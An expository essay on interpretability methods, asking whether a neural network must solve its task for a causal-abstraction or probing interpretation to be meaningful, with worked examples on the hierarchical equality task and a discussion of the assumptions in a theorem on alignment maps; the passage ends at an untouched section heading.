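# Must a neural network solve its task for an interpretation of it to be meaningful?

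## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability research studies how a neural network produces its outputs. A network's behaviour comes almost entirely from numbers adjusted during training, so reading the code that a programmer wrote explains little about why the network gave one answer and not another. Researchers instead build interpretations, which are human-readable accounts of what a network computes or represents inside. Interpretations range from a picture of which parts of an image mattered to a step-by-step procedure that the network supposedly carries out.

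Much interpretability work starts from a network that performs a task well and looks for the procedure it uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about when such a procedure counts as a description of a network. One condition of the theorem is that the network solves its task, which they justify by saying that it would be impractical to evaluate a network that does not perform the task correctly. In their experiments, however, they fit a procedure to language models that had failed to learn the task and to others that had not been trained at all, and they report close matches. It is not obvious how the condition fits with these experiments, partly because "solve" can mean several things.

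### Weights, activations and training

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the lists that the layers produce, called activations, depend on the input. Researchers who want to know what information about an input is present at a particular layer therefore look at that layer's activations.

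A network's weights start out random. Training runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An untrained network still has its random starting weights. It has the same layers as its trained counterpart and gives a definite output for every input, but no example has influenced that output.

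### A task small enough to follow by hand

A task is a function from inputs to correct outputs. The one used most below is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used as a test of relational reasoning. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, brought it to the method that Sutter and colleagues later examined. The input is four objects in two pairs. The correct output is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and false otherwise:

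(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

So A, A, B, B is true, A, B, C, D is true, and A, B, C, C is false. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, each object is a list of four numbers, so each input has sixteen numbers, and the network has three layers of sixteen neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on the same family of methods, works through the task with simple shapes as the objects. Both the network and the procedure in that example solve the task, which is the usual starting point.

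### What "solving the task" can mean

In the strict sense, a network solves a task when it gives the correct output on every input in a stated set. In the theorem, this means that the network must give the correct output the highest probability for every input.

Experiments can rarely establish that much. The objects in the equality task are lists of numbers anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so there are infinitely many possible inputs and a test covers only a sample. Sutter and colleagues report average accuracy above 99% for their trained equality networks. They tested on 10,000 inputs, so a network could have made dozens of errors and still reached that accuracy.

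An average also depends on how the experimenter draws the inputs. If the experimenter drew all four lists independently at random, both pairs would almost always be unequal. The correct answer would then almost always be "true", and a network that always answered "true" would score close to 100%. Sutter and colleagues avoid this by generating inputs so that each pair is equal half of the time.

Balancing the inputs also sets chance accuracy at 50%, the figure Geiger and colleagues give for this task, because true and false are correct equally often when the two equalities vary independently. A network that reliably scores 60% is above chance, so something in the input is making its answers more accurate. But 60% is still far from high accuracy, and even farther from solving the task.

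Networks that do not solve their task also differ from one another, as experiments on language models show. The task in these experiments is indirect object identification. The model reads a short text in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the correct continuation is "Juana". The models come from Pythia, a suite of language models of several sizes made for studying how training and scale change a model. After full training, the models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million had not.

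The two small models failed after training on a great deal of text, and their wrong answers may follow a rule they learned from it. An untrained Pythia model also fails, but its weights are random, so there is no learned rule to find. We can't distinguish these cases by accuracy alone. There are also intermediate cases. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of its training, so a snapshot from before then has had some training but still fails.

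### An algorithm as a causal model

In this literature, an algorithm is a hypothesis about the steps that lead from input to output. Researchers write it as a causal model, which is a set of named variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the variables feeding into it. For the equality task, one such model has a variable for the left equality (x1 = x2), another for the right equality (x3 = x4), and an answer that compares the two. The model is causal because one can set a variable by hand, keep the other rules unchanged, and work out what the answer would have been.

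Many algorithms solve the same task. Besides the one with both equalities, Geiger and colleagues consider an algorithm that stores only the left equality and does the rest in one step, and another that stores only the first object and does all the comparisons at the end. All are right on every input, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them. Their outputs differ when someone changes the stored value.

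### One intervention, worked through

Take A, A, B, C as the base input, the one whose run will be altered. The left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the answer is false. Take A, B, C, C as the source input, from which a value will be borrowed. Its left pair is unequal. Now compute the base again, but with the left equality from the source:

| Run of the algorithm | Left equality | Right equality | Answer |
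|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
| Source: A, B, C, C | false | true | false |
| Base, with the left equality from the source | false | false | true |

The correct answer to both inputs is false, but the algorithm now predicts true. This pair is a useful test because a network that just carried over its final answer from either input would output false. The pair also helps distinguish between possible algorithms. If the borrowed value were the identity of the first object, the prediction would stay false, because the first object is A in both inputs.

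The corresponding operation on a network is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the part of the activations that supposedly holds the left equality. They then run the network on the base input, overwrite the same part with the recorded values, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. The network's result matches the algorithm's only if the network outputs true.

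The "part of the activations" that holds a variable need not be a separate set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons carries a mixture of both. Swapping one neuron's value between runs can therefore give a result that differs from the algorithm's. If the experimenter first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps one of the new coordinates, and then undoes that rotation, the results match the algorithm's.

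An invertible translation of this kind is called an alignment map, a term unrelated to aligning AI with human values. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such a map by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay frozen. Sutter and colleagues used DAS to fit maps to networks that failed at their task, and some of these maps were far more flexible than a rotation.

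### Scoring the network

One match proves little, since a guess would match half of the time. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. For a single intermediate variable and a set of inputs X, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b,s) = A(b,s)\big]$$

where b is the base, s is the source, N(b,s) is the network's output after the intervention, A(b,s) is the algorithm's, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. In practice experimenters sample pairs, because there are too many to try them all.

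The pair above allows three interventions on the algorithm with two equalities. Taking only the left equality from the source predicts true, as in the table. Taking only the right one gives true and true, so the prediction is again true. Taking both reproduces the source's values, and the prediction is false. A network that outputs true, true and false scores three out of three, while one that outputs false every time scores one out of three. Over many balanced pairs, guessing scores about 50%, so an IIA of 50% on this task is no evidence for the algorithm.

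A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy without perfect IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show this with another small network for logical "and", where true is 1 and false is 0. The first neuron computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second neuron computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network answers true when the two neurons' values add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four input pairs.

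Now suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the first neuron's value is taken from the source. The algorithm then has true for both variables and predicts true. The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and outputs false. Sixteen ordered pairs of inputs and two variables give 32 interventions. In six of them the network's output differs from the algorithm's prediction, so the IIA is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. One more training step, on the interventions, changes the weights slightly and raises the IIA to 100% without changing the network's outputs for the four inputs.

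### Faithful is not the same as correct

An interpretation is faithful when it matches what the network does. For Geiger and colleagues, an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network if it is a causal abstraction of that network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network always have matching effects. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100% then measures partial success.

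The plain meaning of "faithful" does not require the network to be right. A network trained on the equality task might learn only to compare the first two objects and answer true whenever they are equal. It would be correct exactly when the last two objects are equal, which is half the time on balanced inputs, so its accuracy would be at chance. It would still be faithful to say that the network reports whether the first two objects are equal. That account also explains the mistakes. On A, A, B, C, the network wrongly answers true because the first two objects match. Conversely, the "and" network above makes no mistakes, but the obvious account of its two neurons is not quite faithful.

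### Why the question is practical

People want interpretations so that they can rely on them. Geiger and colleagues argue for their 2023 method on the grounds that a faithful algorithm can provide guarantees about how a model will behave. If the method would have produced an equally convincing algorithm for a network that had learned nothing, the guarantee is worthless, and someone who uses the model because of it is worse off than someone who knows they have no explanation.

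*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such cases are common. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper lists four kinds of interpretability method that can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input by how much they matter, and probing trains a small model to read a property from the activations. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Causal analysis, the fourth kind, includes interchange interventions.

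Suppose a method gives an IIA of 95% for the same algorithm on both a trained network and an untrained one. The trained network's score is then no evidence that training produced the algorithm, however natural the algorithm looks. The trained network might still implement it, but the method cannot show that it does.

The problem can persist even when the method is restricted to simple alignment maps. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the hypothesis, and finds such cases in experiments. In one case, with a somewhat more expressive map, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper also cautions that finding an imitation does not show that the real variable is absent, since the network may represent it in a form that a linear map cannot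 capture.

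## Decide what the interpretation is meant to show

Whether a network has to solve its task depends on what someone wants to claim about it. If a network compares only the first two objects, chance accuracy rules out the claim that it compares both pairs, but an interpretation that describes the one comparison it does make can still be faithful. Researchers use interpretability methods to support at least five kinds of claim, and only some of them require the network to solve its task.

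### The network implements an algorithm that solves the task

A network that implements an algorithm gives the same outputs as the algorithm. If the algorithm solves the task, the network must solve it too, so one wrong answer refutes the claim that the network implements that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues include a formal version of this requirement in their theorem.

The algorithm's output is always correct, so the network agrees with it on exactly the inputs that the network gets right. A network with 60% accuracy therefore disagrees with the algorithm on 40% of inputs before anyone intervenes on it. A researcher could still make the weaker claim that the network follows the algorithm approximately, or on a smaller set of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide the disagreement, because the experimenter has altered the activations in nearly all the runs it counts, so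 ordinary accuracy is worth checking first.

A network can pass this check and still use a different algorithm from the one proposed. For example, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised by hand six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with the numbers in order, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They built each procedure into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy is almost no help in identifying which procedure a given network uses.

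The activations did differ. Sun and Toneva's score is near 1 when a network's activations resemble another network's as closely as they resemble those of a variant of itself. The score averaged 0.43 between the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva also caution that a match between a network and a proposed algorithm is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the network implements the algorithm. Someone who claims that it does therefore needs both success on the task and a match, and may still be wrong.

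### The network computes this function, right or wrong

This claim is about the outputs that the network actually gives, so those are what the interpretation has to match. Sun and Toneva's definition of a faithful interpretation works this way. They start from a circuit, which is a part of the network's computation that reproduces the network's output on a chosen set of inputs S. An algorithm A that abstracts the circuit K is then a faithful interpretation, up to an error η, if

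$$\text{error}\big(A(x),\,K(x)\big) \le \eta \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

The definition does not include correct answers. Sun and Toneva use "task" to mean the set S alone, without correct outputs.

By this definition, the account in which the network compares only the first two objects has zero error, while the algorithm with two equalities has a nonzero error even though it always solves the task correctly.

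The definition is easy to satisfy if the interpretation doesn't have to be readable. Sun and Toneva point out that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, although not a useful one. Even an untrained network therefore has an interpretation in the formal sense. Solving the task does help in practice. For a task like hierarchical equality, people already know a short rule that gives the correct outputs, and that rule also describes the outputs of any network that solves the task. A network that fails may have no such short description, which would make it harder to interpret, but a description that does fit is no less meaningful.

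In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for the same separation in work on language, distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an interpretation. They advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because a researcher should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. Labels record what people think the model should do, so a test that relies on them will favour interpretations that fit those expectations.

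An explanation can help users make better decisions without describing how the model reached its answer. In one invented example, a system explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. The system highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users quickly find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. A study that measured only how well users performed would conclude that the explanations were good, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The mistake could be serious for a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes it to describe how the model reached that prediction.

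A researcher needs no labels or human judgement to measure how often an interpretation predicts the model's own decisions, which Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity. Fidelity covers only the model's outputs, so testing claims about its intermediate steps also requires interventions. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any interpretation to be perfectly faithful, and propose measuring how faithful one is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. The inputs on which an interpretation is faithful need not be the ones the network gets right.

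### Certain information is present in the activations

A claim that the activations contain some information is weaker still. A researcher might support it by training a probe to read a property from them. The claim could be true even when the network answers wrongly, because later layers might not use the information.

Information about the correct answer can be present even in a network that has learned nothing. The equality network's first layer multiplies the sixteen input numbers by a sixteen-by-sixteen table of weights. If the weights are random, the multiplication is almost certainly reversible, so in principle one can recover all four objects from the result and work out the correct answer. (The non-linear function that follows may discard some of this information.) To learn something about the network from finding the information there, the researcher has to specify how simple the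 probe must be.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small experiment of this sort, using the language model BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on the activations predicted whether a review was positive or negative with above-chance accuracy. This can happen because the words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and random weights need not erase it. The error is to treat the probe's success in decoding a concept as evidence that the network computes that concept. The paper lists this among the failure modes it describes, as a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention as well.

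### The model teaches us something about the world

Scientists often interpret a model to learn about the thing it predicts, such as a disease. In that case, the model's accuracy does matter. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, explains why by treating nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. A statistician fits a model to imitate the box and then studies the model. The conclusions are about the model's mechanism, so they may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly. For Breiman, the obvious test is to give nature and the model the same new input and compare the outputs.

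One of Breiman's examples uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each variable one weight, was only a little better, with an error rate of 17.4%. The size of its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the most important. But when Breiman ran it with only those two, the error rate rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone.

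Breiman then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the error fell to 12.3%. To find the important variables, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error increased. Variables 12 and 17 stood out. Either one alone gave an error of 14.3%, so each contained almost all of the predictive information. He remarks that without a check of predictive accuracy, people might have accepted the ranking from logistic regression.

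A simulation by Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, makes the same point with a known answer. They generated data from the formula

$$Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2 + \text{noise}$$

and fitted three models. For each one they drew partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies. The plots for a linear model were straight lines, because a linear model cannot produce anything else. A random forest had a low error on its training data and a much higher one on new data, and its curves were noisy. A support vector machine, another standard method, had low error on both and came closest to the true curves. The straight lines were a faithful picture of the linear model. They were wrong only as a picture of the process that generated the data.

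Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, name two places where such an inference can fail. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. A conclusion about the world needs both. They add that average accuracy can be too crude a measure, since a model may have much larger errors on one class than on the others. They think an interpretation may still be useful when accuracy is not very high, but that researchers should then check it by other means, such as another experiment. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) treats the relation between the two kinds of accuracy as something to measure within a single model. It divides descriptive accuracy into trueness and precision, since an interpretation method can be right on average and still give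 scattered answers.

The model doesn't have to solve its task, but it does have to predict new cases well enough to support the particular conclusion. Breiman's random forest was wrong about one patient in eight and still gave better information than logistic regression. In Molnar and colleagues' simulation, noise makes perfect prediction impossible. Neither Breiman nor Murdoch and colleagues name a threshold for adequate prediction.

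Good prediction is also not enough. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions that had about the same error on new data, but each gave a different picture of how the inputs related to the output. A scientist who had trained only one of them could easily have mistaken its picture for a fact about the data.

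A network doesn't have to solve its task if the interpretation is meant to explain the network itself. Murdoch and colleagues note that when someone audits a model's predictions, for instance to enforce fairness, descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy. An auditor needs to know whether a credit model discriminates by race even if the model predicts badly.

### An explanation method is correct because it finds the relevant features

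Sometimes a developer wants to test the explanation method itself. They might take pictures whose label depends on one known object and count a saliency map, a picture of which parts of an input supposedly mattered, as correct if it highlights that object. This assumes that the network uses the object. If the network relies on the background instead, the developer will mark an accurate map as wrong because it highlights the background. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about labels applies here too, since the developer has tested the map against an expectation of what the network should do.

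Molnar and colleagues show how much the two kinds of relevance can differ. They trained a model on 20 features to predict a random target unrelated to any of them. The best strategy would have been to predict the average every time, but the training set was small and the model picked up accidental patterns in it. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features that contributed to it, showed that the model relied on a number of them. Permutation importance, the shuffling method that Breiman used, showed on new data that none of them helped the model predict the target. Both results were correct, but a benchmark that defined a relevant feature as one related to the target would have marked SHAP wrong for identifying the features the model used.

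High accuracy does not always show which features a network uses. In the hepatitis data, variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, so an accurate model could rely on either. Accuracy is better evidence when a benchmark's designer makes one feature the only clue to the label. A network that reliably beats chance on new inputs must then be using that feature at least some of the time, even if it is far from solving the task.

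Removing or changing the feature and observing the output gives more direct evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests in which researchers erase the parts of a text that an explanation ranks as most important and check whether the model's decision changes. Molnar and colleagues discuss at length the risk that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A change in the output may then reflect how the model reacts to strange inputs and show little about how it normally uses the feature.

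### Is there anything to explain when a network fails?

One could object that these distinctions are too permissive. An interpretation is supposed to explain how a network does something, so if the network can't do it, there is nothing to explain. A more technical version of the objection is that researchers can match a network's activations to many different procedures if they are free to choose the matching. The task gives them a reason to look for one procedure rather than another, and they lose that reason if the network fails the task.

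Philosophers of computation have considered a similar problem, miscomputation, in which a physical system computes but does so wrongly. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) describes Gualtiero Piccinini's account before criticising it. For Piccinini, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. A mechanism with a function can malfunction, so a theory of computation should explain how errors are possible. A system miscomputes when it fails to carry out every step of the procedure it is supposed to follow, through to the correct output. Piccinini also counts errors caused by bad design, bad programming and incorrect use as miscomputation.

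In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker accepts that miscomputation happens but thinks Piccinini's account fails to distinguish it from breakdown. A machine with a dead battery does not miscompute, because it does not compute at all. In *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018), Tucker concludes that explaining an error requires an account of what the system is computing while it malfunctions. He separates the system's behaviour, which depends only on its physical structure, from the norms for what it should compute, which depend on external factors such as the designer's intentions.

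This separation applies fairly directly to neural networks. The weights determine what the network computes, and the task sets the standard for judging it. Suppose a network correctly works out both equalities in the equality task but answers true only if both pairs are equal. It is wrong when both pairs are unequal, which happens in a quarter of balanced inputs, so its accuracy is 75%. An interpretation can show that both intermediate values are right and that the error is in the last step. A researcher who refused to interpret the network until it succeeded would miss this.

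Dewhurst goes further and denies that miscomputation exists. He imagines an electronic gate built to compute "and", whose sensitivity to voltage changes so that it computes "or". The two functions differ when exactly one input is true, so the gate is now wrong on two of the four inputs. Dewhurst agrees that the gate has malfunctioned, but he holds that to compute is to follow the rule embodied in the physical structure, and the gate still does that. He uses the distinction between errors of functioning and errors of design from Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013), and treats both kinds in the same way. If a program contains a mistake, the machine still runs the program it has, and the fault is the programmer's.

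Dewhurst and Tucker disagree over whether to call the result an error of computation, but both would say that the altered gate computes "or", which is all an interpreter needs to describe a failing network. The objection about the broken calculator is right that nobody can explain how a network solves a task it does not solve, but an interpreter may still be able to explain what the network does instead.

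The worry about free matching is real, but it remains even when a network solves its task. Dewhurst notes that if any mapping between a physical system and a computation counts, then almost any system implements almost any computation, and that philosophers usually respond by adding constraints, for example on the system's causal structure. Sun and Toneva raise the same problem for networks when the alignment is unrestricted. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues concerns this same freedom, and it applies to networks that do solve their task. Limiting the alignment map and making comparisons with other networks address the problem more directly than requiring accuracy.

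Correctness may matter again if an interpretation says what a network represents. On some philosophical accounts, a system computes only if its states represent something, and Dewhurst allows that on those accounts a state that misrepresents could count as a miscomputation. A researcher who says that some activations represent the left equality, but misrepresent it for certain inputs, needs a standard for what those activations should represent. The researcher's claim can still be true if the network doesn't meet that standard.

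### Requirements and evidence for each claim

| Claim | Must the network solve its task? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The network implements an algorithm that solves the task | Yes, on every input that the claim covers | Correct outputs on those inputs, matching effects of interventions under a restricted alignment map, and a worse match for rival algorithms |
| The network computes this function, right or wrong | No | Agreement with the network's own outputs, including its mistakes, and interventions if the claim names intermediate steps |
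| Certain information is present in the activations | No | A probe of stated simplicity that reads the information on new inputs. A claim that the network uses the information also needs interventions |
| The model teaches us something about the world | No, but it must predict new cases well | Error on new data compared with a simple baseline, similar conclusions from other accurate models, and an outside check where accuracy is modest |
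| An explanation method is correct because it finds known relevant features | No, but it must use those features | A change in output when the experimenter changes the features, or above-chance accuracy where they are the only clue to the label |

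## Why the theory of causal abstraction assumes success

Sutter and colleagues prove that a network matches an algorithm far more easily than one might expect if five assumptions hold. The last assumption is that the network solves its task. They give one practical reason for it and one that follows from the definition of causal abstraction. What the theorem implies for networks that fail depends on which reason one accepts.

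### The formal definition

*Causal Abstraction* develops the theory to determine when a readable algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network and when it is only a "just-so" story unconnected to how the network works. The theory treats the network as a causal model too. Each neuron is a variable, and the arithmetic its layer performs is the rule for its value.

Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network (the activations in every layer) into a complete state of the algorithm (a value for every variable). The other, written ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm A describes the network N exactly if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

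$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

Here N_i is the state of the network under intervention i, and A_ω(i) is the state of the algorithm under the corresponding intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it.

The empty intervention, which changes nothing, is one of the cases. *Causal Abstraction* counts the cases for a version of the equality task that uses three shapes. There are 81 inputs to run unaltered, and 531,441 ways to choose one base input and one source input for each of the two equalities.

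In the strictest version of the definition, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no two groups overlap. Sutter and colleagues use a looser version, in which an alignment map φ first translates the activations of each layer into new coordinates. The variables then divide up these coordinates instead of the neurons. To move a variable v from a source run to a base run, the experimenter computes

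$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\ \text{with the coordinates of } v \text{ taken from } \phi(h_s)\big)$$

where h_b and h_s are the layer's activations in the base run and the source run. As with the earlier rotation, the experimenter translates, swaps and translates back, and the remaining layers continue from h′. The definition requires only that φ be invertible. A rotation qualifies, and so does a function that rearranges the activations in an arbitrarily complicated way, as long as it never sends two of them to the same place.

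Nobody could test every conceivable intervention, and many would have no counterpart in the algorithm. For example, if an experimenter sets a coordinate to one million and no run produces that value, nothing determines whether it means "equal" or "unequal". Sutter and colleagues therefore consider input-restricted interventions, whose values all come from actual runs. The source run may itself contain such an intervention. An experimenter can, for instance, swap the left equality in one run and then copy a later value from that run into another. This restriction weakens the requirement, since the algorithm has to match the network under fewer interventions. Researchers normally use this version.

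Sutter and colleagues also require τ to leave the input unchanged and to take the output to be the answer with the highest probability. They adapt their definitions from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's 2019 paper *Abstracting Causal Models*, which does not include this restriction. Suppose a network always gives the opposite of the correct answer to the equality task. Without the restriction, a researcher could swap "true" and "false" when reading the output, and the network would then agree with a correct algorithm on every input. The restriction rules out this swap, so the network disagrees with the algorithm every time.

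### The theorem and its assumptions

According to Theorem 1, any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network if the two together meet five assumptions. This means that some alignment map makes them match under every input-restricted intervention. "Any algorithm" includes only algorithms for the task, because Sutter and colleagues define an algorithm as a hypothesis about how to solve a given task, and its output must be correct when there are no interventions.

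The assumptions are:

1. **Countable inputs.** It must be possible to put the inputs in a list, even an endless one. Text qualifies, because there are finitely many strings of each length, and so do images of a given resolution. The equality task does not strictly qualify, because its objects are made of real numbers.
2. **Injective layers.** Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input. Common components can break this rule. The function ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero.
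3. **Every output reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations must make the later layers give that answer, with no tie. It doesn't matter whether any input produces that setting.
4. **Matching order of computation.** The network must have enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm a place of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
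5. **A network that solves the task.** For every input, the network must give the correct answer the highest probability.

The second assumption, that every layer is injective, ensures that different inputs always produce different activations. This prevents a problem that *Causal Abstraction* describes. If two inputs produced the same activations but the algorithm had different values for them, the activations couldn't be labelled consistently and the abstraction would fail.

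The first four assumptions don't concern correct answers, and an untrained network can meet them. The second is best supported for untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has injective layers, if we ignore computer rounding. For the small equality networks, they have only experimental evidence, having observed no two inputs with the same activations.

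### Two reasons for the fifth assumption

In the main text, Sutter and colleagues give a practical reason for assuming success: evaluating a failing network would be impractical. But they evaluate such networks themselves, and even if doing so were impractical, that would not show whether the theorem's conclusion holds for failing networks.

The appendix gives a different reason. An algorithm that implements the task cannot abstract a network that fails it, because the definition fixes how τ maps the input and output and also covers runs with no intervention. On those runs, the network's top answer must match the algorithm's, which is always correct.

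A single wrong answer therefore rules out every algorithm for the task, no matter which alignment map is used. The theorem would be false without the fifth assumption.

The second assumption differs from the first because a network can violate it and still have an exact abstraction, even though the proof uses it. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example of a small network with weights set by hand to solve the equality task. Its first layer computes the differences between the objects in each pair. Four of the neurons hold the difference between the first two objects, so all four are zero whenever those objects match, whatever their shape. The layer therefore loses information about the input, yet the algorithm with two equalities matches the network under every intervention in the set.

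The practical reason would discourage analysing a failing network at all, but the reason in the appendix leaves open whether an algorithm for a different task describes the network.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs an alignment map one layer at a time. Using the fourth assumption, it first assigns each variable of the algorithm to a single coordinate in some layer and leaves at least one coordinate in each layer spare. It then shows that three conditions hold at every layer:

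- The coordinate assigned to a variable determines that variable's value.
- If the rest of the network runs from this layer, it gives the algorithm's answer.
- The spare coordinates determine the values of all earlier variables.

The map leaves a layer with no variables unchanged, because it needs no translation. In a layer with variables, the map must handle both the activations that arise before any intervention on the layer and the mixtures that an intervention creates.

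The inputs are countable, so the activations in the first group are countable too. The map can translate them so that every coordinate, taken alone, identifies the whole set of activations. A simple way to do this is to number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write the number in every coordinate. Suppose the base input A, A, B, C produces activations number 3, and the source input A, B, C, C produces number 7. Their translations are then

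$$(3, 3, 3, \ldots, 3) \quad\text{and}\quad (7, 7, 7, \ldots, 7)$$

The layers are injective, so each number also identifies the input. The coordinate for the left equality determines whether the first two objects match only because it determines the whole input.

Now the experimenter takes the left equality from the source. If that variable has the first coordinate, the result is

$$(7, 3, 3, \ldots, 3)$$

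No unaltered run produces this list, so nothing yet fixes which activations it translates back to. The 7 means that the left equality is false, and the 3 in the coordinate for the right equality means that the right one is false too, so the algorithm answers "true". By the third assumption, some activations lead the later layers to answer "true". Because the network is continuous, all sufficiently close activations give the same answer, so there are uncountably many to choose from. The map has used only countably many so far, so it can send the list to an unused one, and the network will output "true", matching the algorithm.

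The same construction works for every mixture, and a last step extends the map to all remaining activations while keeping it invertible. The later layers contribute very little to the match, because they only need to be able to produce each answer from some activation. The alignment map contains the information about which answer to produce. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting, since constructing the map requires complete knowledge of the activations and of the network. The theorem shows that the map exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

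The choice of where to send each mixture also distinguishes this map from a rotation. A rotation might happen to give every input a different value in every coordinate, but once the researcher has chosen the rotation, it determines where every mixture goes, and the network may give the wrong answer from there.

The fifth assumption appears in the proof only at layer zero, where the activations are the input. No one has intervened yet, so the second condition requires the whole network, run normally, to give the algorithm's answer. This result for unaltered runs then carries over to later layers.

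The alignment map cannot help with those runs. If nobody changes the coordinates, translating the activations and translating them back gives

$$\phi^{-1}(\phi(h)) = h$$

The network continues from exactly the activations it had before, so the map, however complicated, affects the output only when someone changes something between the two translations.

### A network that always answers "false"

In a simple example, only the fifth assumption fails. Every layer of a network for the equality task copies the sixteen input numbers unchanged, and the final step answers "true" if the first number is greater than 1 and "false" otherwise. The network always answers "false" because all the input numbers lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

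The network meets the other four assumptions. If the inputs contain only numbers with finitely many decimal places, they are countable. Copying preserves all the information in them. An experimenter who sets the first number to 2 in any layer gets the answer "true", so both answers are reachable. Sixteen numbers per layer are more than enough for the algorithm's variables. The third assumption, reachability, is easy to overlook, but a network that answered "false" for all possible activations would violate it too, and we couldn't tell which violation was responsible.

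The network is right half of the time on balanced inputs, but it outputs "false" for A, A, B, B when the correct output is "true". No alignment map can change that output, so no algorithm for the equality task abstracts the network.

Sutter and colleagues don't discuss actual interventions on the network that always answers "false", but the part of their proof that deals with mixtures does not require the network's ordinary answers to be correct. It requires that the inputs that went into the mixture can be identified and that some activations produce the required answer. This network meets both conditions, so an alignment map exists under which its output agrees with the algorithm whenever an intervention brings in a value from a different run. The two disagree only when the activations are the same as in an ordinary run that the network gets wrong.

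These disagreements can be a tiny share of all cases. With three shapes as objects, the correct answer is "true" for 45 of the 81 inputs, so a network of this kind would be wrong on 45 unaltered runs, and again when the source is the same as the base for those inputs. But this example has more than half a million cases, so the network could still agree with the algorithm on over 99.9% of them. This helps to explain how Sutter and colleagues could report close matches for failing networks even though, by their own definition, those networks do not implement the algorithm.

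### Taking the network's own outputs as the task

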